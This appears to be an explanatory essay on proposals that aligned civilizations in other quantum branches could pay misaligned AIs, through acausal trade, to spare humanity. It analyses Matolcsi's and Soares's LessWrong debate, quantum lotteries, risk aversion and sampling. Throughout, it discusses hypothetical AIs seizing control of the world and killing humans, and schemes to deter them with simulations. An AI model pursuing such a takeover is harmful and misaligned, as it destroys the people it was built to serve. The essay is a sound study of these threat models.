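# Predicting what misaligned AIs in other branches would want, in order to pay them

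## The proposed payment and the objection that the payer cannot know whom to pay

Some people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence expect that a future AI could take control of the world from its makers and use it for goals they never intended. Such a system is called a misaligned AI. A standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as it can get. It doesn't hate humans, but they live on a planet full of metal it could use, so they die unless it has some reason to leave them alone.

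A small literature, most of it on the web forum LessWrong, discusses whether anyone could give a misaligned AI a reason to spare the humans in its power. Those humans have nothing to offer, since the AI can take whatever they own. The proposed payer is an aligned civilization in a place the misaligned AI can never reach. An aligned civilization is one that kept control of its future and has advanced AI that serves its values.

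The branches in this proposal are usually those of the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics. On that reading, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own history, and the histories have no contact afterward. If small physical accidents can add up to determine whether an AI project is careful or botched, humanity keeps control in some branches and loses it in others. Some writers appeal to a larger multiverse, with universes that never shared a past with this one. The bargain works the same way there, so "branch" can cover both.

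Branches differ in weight, called measure, which plays the role that probability plays in a single world. A history that depends on two quantum coincidences in a row, each with even odds, has a quarter of the measure of the history it split from. People use measure because counting worlds may make no sense if the universe is infinite, as Dávid Matolcsi notes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), the fullest defence of the proposal.

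### Paying an AI that nobody will ever meet

Suppose a paperclip-maximizing AI has just taken over in one branch. It could take the entire reachable universe, or leave Earth to the humans and take the rest. In another branch, an aligned civilization adopts a policy of working out which misaligned AIs exist elsewhere and what they want, and predicting which of them spare their humans. For each paperclip maximizer that does, the civilization builds paperclips in its own branch.

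The proposed payment is an acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. Paperclips cannot move between branches, so the AI gains only if it cares about paperclips wherever they exist, including places it will never see. The civilization must likewise care about people it will never meet.

The idea that a prediction can replace an agreement comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts $1 million in box A if it expects you to take only box A, and leaves A empty if it expects you to take both boxes. Box B always holds $1,000. The predictor has already acted by the time you choose. If it is right with probability q, taking only A yields q × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both yields (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only A yields more on average when q is above 50.05%. The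 predictor can therefore be quite inaccurate, as Nate Soares stresses in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). But its action must depend, at least slightly, on what you would do.

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, assumes that a capable AI would reason in this way, but he thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. Such an AI cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. It would take advantage of a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate whatever the AI does. A civilization that paid every misaligned AI regardless of its conduct would be like that rock, and its payments would give the AIs no reason to cooperate.

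The proposal works only if the AI expects the payment to be worth more to it than what it gives up by sparing the humans. Soares writes, "Someone still needs to pay it."

A little algebra shows what goes into the test. Take an AI with linear values, on which twice the resources are worth twice as much. Say sparing the humans costs it c in every branch where it rules, and those branches have measure n. The aligned civilization pays g in branches of measure m, and predicts the AI's conduct correctly with probability q. Sparing the humans is the better policy for the AI when

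m × (2q − 1) × g > n × c.

Matolcsi suggests paying ten planets in return for one, though he says the number ten is made up. If both sides have equal measure, the AI should accept when the civilization predicts the AI's conduct correctly more than 55% of the time. If the payer's branches have only a tenth of the measure, ten planets would let the AI break even only if prediction were perfect, so the payer has to offer more.

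The cost c may be larger than one planet. An AI that spares Earth might have to start its industry somewhere less convenient, and during the delay distant galaxies drift permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, roughly one part in five billion of everything reachable. He estimates that rival alien civilizations could raise the loss to at most one part in a hundred million. He thinks a ten-millionth of a future civilization's resources could go to payments like this, because enough people alive today would want their families saved. If those figures are roughly right and the two kinds of branch have comparable measure, the payer can cover the cost.

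But g measures value to the AI, and planets are only a convenient unit, so ten planets' worth of gold obelisks would be worthless to an AI that wants paperclips.

### From deterrence to trade

The earliest version that Matolcsi knows of avoided this problem by assuming a rogue AI with a known goal. In 2007 Rolf Nelson posted a scheme to SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligent AI. In his example, a rogue AI wanted to finish a long calculation and was about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson proposed promising publicly, in advance, that if a friendly AI arrived instead, he would ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI in a simulated world. The friendly AI would let the copy finish its calculation if it changed its ways, and switch it off if it moved to destroy mankind. The real rogue AI, having read the promise, could not be certain that it was not the copy.

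Nelson developed the idea on a blog between October and December 2007. In one entry, *Adam Elga on deterrence*, he noted that Elga, a philosopher, had made a similar argument about human beings three years earlier. Elga had concluded that a rational villain should let himself be deterred, though he admitted some discomfort with this conclusion. Another entry contains what is in effect the first worked example of the test. Nelson imagined an idealized AI that cares only about a reward signal and expects a reward of 1 if it takes over ruthlessly and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves people reasonable freedom. If ruthlessness gets no reward inside a simulation, the AI should choose the gentler option once it thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is more than about 1 in 1,000.

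Nelson's blog also lists six ways the plan could fail. For instance, the AI might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations, or its makers might have built in an axiom that its world is real. The list omits the possibility that the promiser does not know what the AI wants. Nelson's examples specify the AI's goal as either a stated calculation or a reward signal. Readers of the scheme noticed this gap. A rogue AI might want digits of pi, large Mersenne primes, or any of countless obscure mathematical constants, and no one can promise to satisfy every such goal.

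Nelson's scheme was mostly a deterrent based on a penalty. Later discussion moved towards exchange, in which the AI gains by cooperating and loses nothing it already had by refusing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed a related idea, "anthropic capture", in his book *Superintelligence*. Soares spent much of his 2022 post arguing against ambitious hopes, such as inducing an AI to hand over half the reachable universe or threatening it with low rewards in simulations. A commenter asked about a more modest proposal, in which humans in branches where alignment succeeds trade on behalf of those in branches where it fails. The commenter reasoned that the two kinds of branch should have roughly comparable weight if alignment is not close to impossible.

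Matolcsi, replying two years later, collected three objections from Soares's answers. One was that the winning branches may have almost no measure. A person can be 20% confident of success without 20% of the branches succeeding, because the person may be uncertain about a fact that is the same in nearly all of them. If success now needs 75 quantum coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the winning branches have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the measure, so the survivors could hardly buy a single star with everything they own. Matolcsi answers that the relevant branches need not have split off recently, and that civilizations that split from this one two hundred years ago would suffice.

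A second objection was that the winners might prefer to spend their resources at home. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half-sized ones, which would leave no gain from the exchange. Matolcsi disagrees. He says many people would give up a few planets out of billions to save an Earth, and he is prepared to pay from his own share. He acknowledges that the deal is bad for someone who values every additional planet equally.

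Both disputes are about whether a willing payer exists. This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that some civilizations succeed, with enough measure to matter, and are willing to pay. It also assumes that at least some misaligned AIs would respond to an offer from a payer they can never meet. Under these assumptions, the objection that the payer cannot know whom to pay still stands.

### Paperclips, gold obelisks and everything else

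Matolcsi quotes a comment in which Soares says "it's not like every UFAI likes paperclips in particular". (UFAI, short for "unfriendly AI", is an older name for a misaligned AI.) Soares thinks the truth is closer to "1% survive and 1% make paperclips and 1% make giant gold obelisks", and so on through many other outcomes, than to the natural picture in which humanity survives in 1% of branches and paperclips fill the other 99%. He adds that the survivors would "have a hard time figuring out exactly what killed their brethren".

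Elsewhere in the same discussion, he allowed that survivors might devote some stars to a mixture of goals that human-built AIs could plausibly have, and in return get humans an asteroid in many branches. He thought this trade was a shaky prospect that depended on low transaction costs and on how well the parties could see each other.

Soares's post also mentions gold obelisks, but first as something the buyers might want. He asks why anyone running simulations would pay an AI to spare humans in particular, when they could pay it for obelisks instead. This objection doesn't apply if we assume a payer who wants humans spared. In the comment, the obelisks are what the AI wants, and the question is whether a buyer who cares about humans can work out what to pay with. The post touches on this too. Aliens who share a universe with the AI, and meet it at the edge of its expansion, could buy stored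 scans of human minds and pay in paperclips specifically, whereas a distant payer would have to spread its spending over a broad range of goals.

The comment runs together two difficulties, which can occur separately.

Identification is the problem of knowing what the AI wants. If every misaligned AI in the multiverse wanted the same thing, the aligned civilization could spend its whole budget on a single kind of payment. But if it had no idea what that thing was, it would still probably buy something worthless to every AI it hoped to influence. It cannot examine any failed AI or question survivors, because the failures all happened in branches it cannot observe. Matolcsi's answer about measure may even make this harder. Including branches that split off two hundred years ago brings in more payers, but probably also AIs whose makers had a different history and different engineering habits,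 and the payer has to guess what those AIs want too.

Nelson's blog proposed an "Open Promise" with its terms left blank. After success, people would ask an advanced AI to pick the most effective promise they could have made beforehand, and would then keep it, using at most one hundred-thousandth of their resources. Nobody has to know today whether those resources should go toward paperclips, because the prediction would be made later by a civilization with access to far better minds and as much time as it likes. This makes identification easier, though nobody can currently estimate by how much, and even a very capable predictor needs some evidence to work from.

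Dilution is the problem of how much each candidate can get, and it would arise even for a civilization with a complete and accurate catalogue of misaligned AIs. Suppose the civilization sets aside a thousand planets. If all the AIs want paperclips, they can expect a thousand planets of paperclips. If there are a hundred value types, or classes of AIs that want the same thing, an equal split gives each type ten planets, which is the amount Matolcsi offers. With a million types, each gets a thousandth of a planet, and an AI asked to give up a whole Earth for that seems to have good reason to refuse. Matolcsi's reply begins with what this calculation leaves out. It divides the payment among the types but does not also divide the branches in which the payer is asking for an Earth.

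## Dividing one budget among a vast number of possible AIs

The most extreme form of the dilution worry is in a comment by the user quetzal_rainbow under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The comment is about a version of the proposal in which the payer simulates each candidate AI's takeover and gives ten planets to every AI that spares its humans. If it takes 100 bits, or 100 yes-or-no answers, to say which misaligned AI a civilization has built, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. Covering them all would take about 10³⁰ simulations and 10³¹ planets. By the commenter's figures, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons and the Earth about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so there is only enough matter for about 10³⁰ planets.

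The comment puts 2¹⁰⁰ at about 10³³, but it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the error affects the result. The commenter estimates that a payer using its entire universe could run 10²⁹ simulations. With the comment's total, an AI would put its chance of being in a simulation at one in 10,000, and an offer of ten planets would be worth a thousandth of a planet on average. With the correct total, the chance is about one in 13 and the offer is worth about 0.8 of a planet, almost enough to make up for the planet the AI gives up.

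But the correction doesn't save the proposal. No civilization would spend its whole universe this way, and ten more bits would bring the number of candidates back up to 10³³. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe what a misaligned AI wants, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of plain text. So a good reply has to work however many candidates there are.

### Drawing one AI by quantum lottery

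Matolcsi replies that a single civilization doesn't have to pay every AI on the list. It can "spin a big quantum wheel" and pay only the AI the wheel lands on.

Suppose all 2¹⁰⁰ value types are equally common. The civilization assigns a different sequence of 100 heads and tails to each type. It then makes 100 quantum measurements, each equally likely to come up heads or tails, and spends its whole budget on the type whose sequence comes up. On the many-worlds interpretation, the civilization's history splits into 2¹⁰⁰ branches, one for each sequence, so it builds paperclips in one branch, gold obelisks in another, and so on. If some types are more common, the civilization can assign more sequences to them.

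Each type therefore receives payment in only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the aligned civilizations' measure. The offer can still be worth accepting, because the type also rarely has to give anything up. It rules only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the misaligned AIs' measure, so it spares an Earth in only that share of their branches.

The randomness should come from quantum events. If every payer used the same distant digits of pi to choose which type of AI to pay, they would choose the same type in every branch. That type would receive everything and the others nothing, and a capable AI could compute the digits and find out that it had lost.

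Matolcsi made the same argument in a footnote to his post, but said he was "a little worried" that he had it wrong because this kind of reasoning is hard. Some algebra shows when the argument is correct.

### Why the number of types cancels

Let h be the total measure of the branches that aligned civilizations control, and let f be the average fraction of a universe that they spend on payments. Let m be the total measure of the branches that misaligned AIs control, and let c be the fraction of a universe that an AI loses by sparing its humans. Let qᵢ be the share of misaligned AIs that are of type i.

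If the payers divide their budget in line with these shares, type i receives h × f × qᵢ across all the branches. If it spares its humans wherever it rules, it loses m × c × qᵢ. An AI with linear values, which cares equally about all branches in proportion to their measure, comes out ahead when

h × f × qᵢ > m × c × qᵢ.

The share qᵢ appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

h × f > m × c.

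The result doesn't depend on the number of types. As an example, suppose aligned civilizations hold 1% of the measure, misaligned AIs hold the other 99%, the payers set aside one ten-thousandth of their universes for payment, and an AI gives up one hundred-millionth of its universe by sparing the humans. The amounts below are in universes, weighted by measure.

| Number of equally common types | Payment to each type | Cost to each type | Payment ÷ cost |
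|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 101 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 101 |
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 101 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻³⁹ | 101 |

For an AI that adds up gains and losses over all branches, the payment and the cost shrink together as the number of types grows.

Type i would receive the same total, h × f × qᵢ, if every payer gave a little to every type instead of using a lottery. Matolcsi makes a similar point about simulations in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*: an AI that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between a million payments of ten planets each and a single payment of ten million planets.

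A lottery becomes useful when equal shares would be too small to buy anything. If a payer divides a ten-thousandth of 10⁸⁰ protons among 2¹⁰⁰ types of AI, each type gets about 10¹⁹ kilograms of matter, the mass of a rocky asteroid some 200 kilometres across. That is enough for plenty of paperclips. With 2²⁰⁰ types, each gets about ten nanograms, which is too little for even one paperclip. A payer that instead draws one type at random and gives it the whole budget can still make whole planets' worth of paperclips, but only in the very small fraction of the multiverse where the draw picks a type that wants them.

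Other people in the discussion reached much the same condition. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that something should work out if the total resources spent bailing out endangered civilizations, weighted by measure, exceed the total needed to keep those civilizations going, assuming the AIs have roughly linear returns and a sensible decision theory. Soares, who doubts that the trade will amount to much, agreed on the form of the test. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the offer is worth 1/(X × Y) of a universe, which has to exceed the cost of preserving the humans. Neither version includes the number of things an AI might want.

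### How much the payers have to spend

The outcome now depends on the other four quantities rather than the number of types, and some people's guesses about those quantities fail the test. Greenblatt suggested, as a conservative case, that evolved life gets around 1% of the measure and will spend a millionth of its resources on saving others. The product is one hundred-millionth. If c is also one hundred-millionth, which is Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, then the payment exceeds the cost by only 1%, and an AI with any doubt about the payer would turn it down.

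Matolcsi's budget of one ten-millionth of what the payers own covers ten times the cost when the two kinds of branch have equal measure. It breaks even when aligned civilizations have about 9% of the measure. At 1%, it covers only a tenth of the cost, so the payers need to spend about one part in a million of what they own to break even.

It's hard to say whether that is a lot. Matolcsi imagines dividing the reachable universe equally among everyone alive today. Eighty people would then own a hundred-millionth of it, and about 8,000 people would own a millionth. 8,000 is a small fraction of eight billion, but those people would have to give up their entire shares, or a much larger group would have to give up a little each. Also, f is an average over all aligned civilizations, including those that contribute nothing. If only one in a hundred takes part, each participant has to spend a hundred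 times as much.

The cost c may also be higher than a year's delay suggests. Greenblatt guessed that the relevant scale of payment for not killing people was between a billionth and a ten-millionth. He thought the cost would be much higher than a ten-millionth if the payer also wanted to change how an AI takes over, and not only what it does once it has nearly complete control. Strong competition between AIs would raise the cost too, because any delay could let a rival win. An AI that prefers paperclips now to paperclips later would also discount the payment.

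Soares also raised the possibility of competing offers, such as an AI in another branch offering two planets' worth of paperclips for one planet's worth of staples. If the paperclip maximizer can use Earth to fulfill that trade, it loses the trade by sparing the humans, so c has to include the value of the best rival offer. Matolcsi expects few rivals to offer much for Earth in particular, because most AIs have nothing there that they want to protect. An AI with linear values has no reason to give more than one planet for Earth, while some humans would gladly give ten.

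A budget too small to cover the full cost can still save humans in some branches. If the payers can cover a tenth of the cost, they could ask each AI to make its own quantum draw and spare its humans in a tenth of its branches. The AI's cost then falls by a factor of ten, which makes the offer worth taking. Soares warned that an AI that hears about the offer might spare humanity in so small a fraction of branches that it hardly matters to anyone. To get the AI to spare its humans more often, the payers have to make the size of the payment depend on how often it does so.

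A civilization with a small share of the measure could still save a larger share of Earths, because an Earth full of people is worth far more to the civilization than the planet is to the AI, and the civilization can pay with distant planets that nobody lives on. The commenter TsviBT first thought that a civilization with 10% of the resources could bargain for at most 10% of the other Earths, and then withdrew the point. That limit would hold if the civilization had to hand over one Earth's worth of its universe's value for each Earth it saved.

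The worked example leaves some room for mistakes. If the payers predict each AI's conduct correctly a fraction a of the time, the useful part of the payment is multiplied by 2a − 1, as it was for a single AI. With a payment 101 times the cost, they need to be right only about 50.5% of the time.

### Wrong guesses, averages and a single world

The user avturchin reached the same cancellation through an odd thought experiment about resurrecting the dead. Someone who wants to bring back a particular person fills a computer file with quantum random bits and runs whatever mind results. The chance of getting the right person is extremely small. But an enormous number of people in other branches are trying the same thing for people they have lost, and the resulting mind may be exactly the person one of them wants back. If everyone agrees to look after whoever turns up, each person who is missed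 gets resurrected somewhere.

avturchin applied this to the payments. A payer that sets out to model the AI in one branch and gets it wrong has modelled an AI in some other branch, and somebody else's mistake covers the AI that this payer missed. The argument holds only if the mistakes land on AIs that somebody really builds, in about the right proportions, and whether they do is a question about the payer's distribution.

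From there, avturchin concluded that the payer can ignore how many branches there are and consider only the chance of creating an aligned AI, estimated at about 10%, give or take a factor of ten. avturchin then suggested offering ten planets of paperclips for each planet with humans. This is barely enough if aligned civilizations have 10% of the measure and misaligned AIs have 90%, because the ten planets are then worth about 1.1 times what the AI gives up. At 1%, they're worth only about a tenth of that, and the payer would have to offer about a hundred planets for the AI to break even.

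Another commenter suggested that a payer could skip the lottery and run a computation that approximates an average over the candidates. The comment is brief, but the payer could, for example, sample a thousand AIs and give each a thousandth of the budget. Every type would still receive the same total across branches as under the lottery. The commenter guessed that anyone who can sample at random from some set of worlds must be able to do this. Generating random computer programs until one turns out to be a trading partner would work much worse, since hardly any random program is an AI that somebody would build.

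Greenblatt thought the argument should also work with no simulations and no multiverse, for an AI that is updateless and starts from reasonable probabilities. An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Suppose there is only one history, and that beforehand an aligned civilization had a 1% chance of controlling it and a misaligned AI had a 99% chance. The calculation is the same as before, with probabilities in place of measures, and qᵢ still cancels.

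But this version requires more of the AI, which must give up a planet because of what a civilization would have done for it in a world that never came about. By the time the AI decides, it has already won, so if there is only one history, the payer doesn't exist anywhere. James Faville argues that an AI that keeps wanting more resources would readily make deals like this, and would discount the payer's wealth by the chance, judged beforehand, that the payer would exist. Elsewhere in the discussion, Anthony DiGiovanni says that he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. An AI with his attitude would keep the planet. Even Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, no longer fully endorses it, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

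The multiverse version avoids this difficulty because the payments really happen, so the AI doesn't have to give anything up for paperclips that don't exist.

### Costs that grow with the number of types

The calculation so far leaves out the work of finding out what each AI wants and predicting what it will do. Suppose this takes a fixed amount of resources, k, for each type that a civilization studies. A civilization that insists on paying all N types in its own branch uses N × k before it makes any paperclips. With 2¹⁰⁰ types and the budget above, studying one type has to take less matter than the 200-kilometre asteroid that the type would receive. With 2²⁰⁰ types, it has to take less than ten nanograms, which seems impossible if prediction requires anything like a detailed simulation.

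This is where the lottery earns its place. A payer that draws one type studies only that type, and the condition becomes

h × (f − k) > m × c.

N doesn't appear in it. Even if half the budget were spent studying the winner, the payment in the worked example would still be about 50 times the cost. Drawing a thousand types would multiply k by a thousand, so a payer should draw fewer if prediction uses up much of the budget. All of this assumes a civilization can draw a type at random without first listing and studying every candidate. Matolcsi thinks it could do this by simulating how such AIs come to be built.

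The AI's prediction also gets easier, because it only needs to predict that payers run fair lotteries and reward AIs that spare their humans. It doesn't need to know which type any particular payer drew, and a paperclip maximizer has to predict the same thing as an obelisk maximizer. Greenblatt points out that an AI makes most of the sacrifice during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not be very good at predicting distant civilizations. At that stage, a simple policy that treats every type alike should be easier to predict than a separate arrangement with each type.

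The payers don't have to coordinate either. If each draws the types of AI it pays independently from the same distribution, their payments add up in the right proportions. But if they all chose the types that are easiest to study, AIs with obscure goals would bear a loss and receive no payment.

The AI also has to weigh branches in roughly the way the calculation does, because its own weights determine whether it accepts. In the worked example, an AI could give the payers' branches a hundredth of the weight the calculation gives them and still gain slightly by accepting. An AI that counted branches and ignored their weights would get no stable answer, because every coin the payer flips creates more branches. There is a standard way to assign weights within quantum mechanics, but not for a wider multiverse. Greenblatt expects that some notion of weight will turn out to work there, but he allows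 that people might disagree about what it is.

### AIs that would turn the lottery down

The number of types cancels out only if the AI multiplies what it gives up, as well as the payment, by its small share of the measure. An AI might instead reason from its actual situation. It has already taken over, so if it gives up the Earth, it loses a whole planet for certain, while the chance that any given payer drew its number is tiny. For an AI that reasons this way, the original 2¹⁰⁰ objection is correct.

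Risk aversion makes this worse. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, defines an AI as risk-averse in resources if each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The paper's main example is an AI whose utility from owning w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This function rises quickly with the AI's wealth and then flattens out, never going above 1. At $394 it reaches about 98% of its maximum, so the AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe.

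A lottery doesn't work for this AI because its utility has a ceiling. A chance p of any prize is worth at most p to it, while one cent for certain is worth about 0.0001. It would therefore take the cent over any chance of the universe smaller than about 1 in 10,000. Becoming rich doesn't change this, because a utility function of this form leads to the same choices between gambles at every level of wealth. If an AI like this regards the quantum draw as a gamble on its own holdings, then one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ is worth less to it than the smallest speck of the Earth, however large the prize.

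An AI can be much less risk-averse than this and still refuse. The paper also considers an AI whose utility flattens out 10,000 times more slowly, which makes it almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000. But by the same reasoning, this AI would prefer $100 for certain to any chance of getting the universe below about 1 in 10,000.

Forethought's paper recommends training AIs to be risk-averse so that people who share a world with them can buy their cooperation with modest payments that are likely to arrive. A lottery across branches instead offers an enormous payment with almost no chance of arriving. It may therefore be impossible to use a lottery to buy the cooperation of an AI that people in its own branch could easily pay.

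But risk aversion doesn't matter if the branches are all real and the AI cares about the total number of paperclips in all of them, because the quantum lottery then involves no risk. Somebody draws its number in a share of the branches that it can calculate in advance. When h × f is greater than m × c, sparing the humans raises the total for certain, and an AI that prefers a larger total will spare them however quickly its returns diminish.

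Or the AI might have diminishing returns within each branch and add up the results across branches, weighted by measure. This improves the deal, because the AI gives up the Earth in a branch where it owns everything else and is paid in a branch where it would otherwise have nothing. If it values a branch at the square root of its resources there, the payment in the worked example is worth about 20,000 times what the AI gives up, compared with 101 times before, and qᵢ still cancels. But the payer should offer smaller prizes to more winners. If it draws 100 types and gives each a hundredth of the budget, the payments are worth ten times as much in total to AIs like this.

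Neither a lottery nor an even split would influence an AI that cares only about its own branch. The payer could influence it only by making it doubt which world it is in, which requires a simulation.

Nobody knows how common these AIs would be. Matolcsi thinks others in the discussion are far too confident that the first AI to take over would be an updateless expected utility maximizer, since humans aren't like that. This is one of his reasons for preferring to simulate a million AIs and pay each ten planets. An AI that maximizes its total across the branches would value that no more than a single payment of ten million planets, but an AI that considers its own chance of being paid would find it much more persuasive.

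## Sampling the misaligned AIs that might exist

The number of value types cancels out only if the paying civilizations sample each type about as often as it occurs. A civilization that samples paperclip maximizers too often leaves less for AIs that want other things. If it mostly samples AIs that nobody builds, it wastes most of its budget.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi expects accurate sampling to be easy for a civilization that can simulate how such AIs get built. If the civilization uses the lottery, it doesn't have to estimate how common each type of AI is. It can simulate one history in which an AI takes over, find out what that AI wants, and pay for that. This samples the AIs fairly as long as the simulated history is a fair draw from the real ones.

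### Where a sample could come from

The civilization could start by reconstructing the Earth at some point in its own past, say ten years before its first very advanced AI, and simulating it forward repeatedly, with fresh random numbers in place of the quantum events. In some runs, people would build a misaligned AI. These AIs should resemble the ones in nearby branches, because each run would start with the engineers, computers and training data that existed at that point.

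Each run takes the computing power needed to simulate a planet full of people in enough detail that their research goes the way it really would. The simulated people might be conscious, and putting them through an AI takeover would be terrible.

The civilization also has to discard every run in which nothing goes wrong, which may be nearly all of them. If Soares is right that nearly all the branches from a given moment end the same way, a civilization that reruns its last ten years will succeed in nearly every run. To get failures, it would have to start the runs further back, or make the simulated people less careful and guess how common such people are.

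If simulation turned out to be too hard, Matolcsi would instead use physical planets where life evolves and builds AI, with fake stars to hide what is happening outside. This would be very slow, since life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a species that could build computers. A new planet would also probably produce a different species.

A civilization could instead watch species that already exist. Soares describes winners who watch evolved life in their territory until some species is about to launch a misaligned AI, and then use that AI as their sample. They don't have to model the species' history, and the sample can't include an AI that could never have existed. But Soares points out that there may be no such species within reach, and that hiding from one may take a lot of resources. The winners would need to hide because a species that notices powerful neighbours might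 build a different AI, or none at all.

Timing could also bias the sample. If a species built its AI long before the civilization arrived, that AI has probably spread into space and become a rival, so the species left to watch are those that developed late. An AI that learned from alien data may also be a poor guide to the AIs that humans build.

Programs can be enumerated without modeling the history that would produce an AI. A computer can list every possible program, shortest first, and run each for a limited time to see whether it behaves like an AI with goals. The usual rule halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. But if it takes a billion bits to write down a particular AI, a random string of that length has a one in 2-to-the-power-of-a-billion chance of matching it. The weights would also be wrong, because what an AI wants depends on how people trained it, and a short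 description doesn't make a goal more common.

A better version would list short programs that simulate whole universes, each with simple laws and a simple beginning, and let AIs arise inside them. One of these programs might generate all the real branches with the right weights. But it would have to simulate billions of years of cosmic history, and no civilization inside a single branch has nearly enough computing power for that.

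### Plausible civilizations and actual ones

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that realistic simulations would not give payers a fair sample, because payers could sample "plausible dead civilizations rather than actual dead civilizations".

A plausible dead civilization is one that could have existed as far as the payer can tell. An actual one has appreciable measure, because physical events lead to it from the Big Bang. Soares thinks this distinction remains even if many-worlds makes everything plausible happen somewhere, because nearly all the measure belongs to a small fraction of the histories that look plausible.

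He pictures the possibilities as a disk with thin, wiggly curves drawn all over it. The points on the curves are the histories that really have measure. It's easy to pick a random point on the disk, and even to draw a curve that might have gone through it, but much harder to pick a point on one of the real curves, because they cover so little of the disk.

Suppose the disk has 2²⁰ points, or about a million, and the curves go through 2¹⁰ of them, or about a thousand. Say each point on a curve stands for one type of AI, and all these types are equally common. A payer that can't see the curves spreads its draws evenly over the whole disk, so only one draw in 1,024 lands on an AI that exists. Each real type gets 1/1,024 of what it would get from a payer that could see the curves. Each bit of mismatch halves the payment, so the mismatch here is 10 bits.

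Soares uses another picture, a box of gas, to explain why payers can't simply compute where the curves are. Suppose someone squeezes a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) into a corner of the box and then releases it. Later, anyone who knows the temperature and pressure can write down a realistic arrangement of the molecules. But if you ran the laws of motion backwards from that arrangement, the molecules would almost certainly not return to the corner. To find an arrangement the gas could really be in, you have to start with the molecules in the corner and follow them forward from there.

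Starting the simulation partway through history doesn't help much. Soares considers someone who guesses how the gas looked ten minutes ago, when it was slightly more compressed, and simulates the ten minutes since. The guessed arrangement is still almost certainly one the gas could never have reached. He would say the same of a payer that reconstructs a checkpoint shortly before the first advanced AI. By this analogy, the payer would have to start simulating near the Big Bang.

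If the corner was an eighth of the box, someone who doesn't track the molecules lacks three bits of information about each one, or about 2 × 10²⁴ bits in all. Soares's guesses for civilizations are far smaller. He thought a distant branch of humanity that devoted whole stars to the problem would probably still be 50 or more bits short, and could easily be 1,000 bits short. He thought it very generous to suppose that a ten-millionth of the universe could be enough to get a distribution within 50 bits of the truth. He didn't derive these numbers, and he said he was very uncertain about them.

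Soares was replying to an example he had made up on the other side's behalf. Suppose one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, a fictional world whose people are unusually good at cooperating, and the rest resemble Earth and die. The survivors flip 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion dead civilizations, and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Soares says this still leaves each dead civilization with "one-in-a-quintillion" of the universe, enough to sustain it. But a billionth of a millionth is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), which is a thousand times more than he says.

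The correction is worth about 10 bits, which isn't enough to rescue the example. At Soares's rate of one part in 2⁷⁵ of a universe per star, a quadrillionth of a universe buys about 40 million stars. A mismatch of 50 bits reduces this to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of a star, roughly the mass of the Moon if the star is like the Sun. Even if the survivors spent everything they had, they could offer only about a thirtieth of a star.

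### What a mismatch costs

Let pᵢ be the share of the payers' total budget that goes to type i, and let qᵢ be type i's true share of the misaligned AIs, as before. An AI of type i with linear values now comes out ahead when

h × f × pᵢ > m × c × qᵢ,

or equivalently

pᵢ / qᵢ > (m × c) / (h × f).

If pᵢ equals qᵢ, this is the condition from the previous section. In that section's example, the payment was 101 times the cost, so the right-hand side is 1/101. A type will still accept if the payers draw it a hundredth as often as they should, but will refuse if they draw it a two-hundredth as often.

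The loss in bits for type i is log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ). Averaged over the misaligned AIs, the loss is

D = Σ qᵢ × log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

Only D reduces the payment relative to the cost. The entropy of q is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it takes on average to say which type somebody has built, and the cross-entropy is that entropy plus D. Soares wrote that only a tiny fraction of the payers' offers would match what a real AI wants, a fraction "exponentially small in the crossentropy" between their model and the truth. That fairly describes how rare the matching offers are. But if there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally common types and the payers sample them perfectly, the cross-entropy is 100 bits and D is zero. The trade still works because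 each type's sacrifices are as rare as the offers to it.

Elsewhere Soares asks how much more entropy the payers' distribution has than the true one. On the disk, this difference is 20 bits minus 10 bits, or 10 bits, which is the right answer because the payers spread their draws evenly over a region that contains all the curves. It gives the wrong answer if the payers are certain that every AI wants paperclips when in fact every AI wants gold obelisks. Both distributions then have zero entropy, so the difference is zero, even though no AI gets anything it wants.

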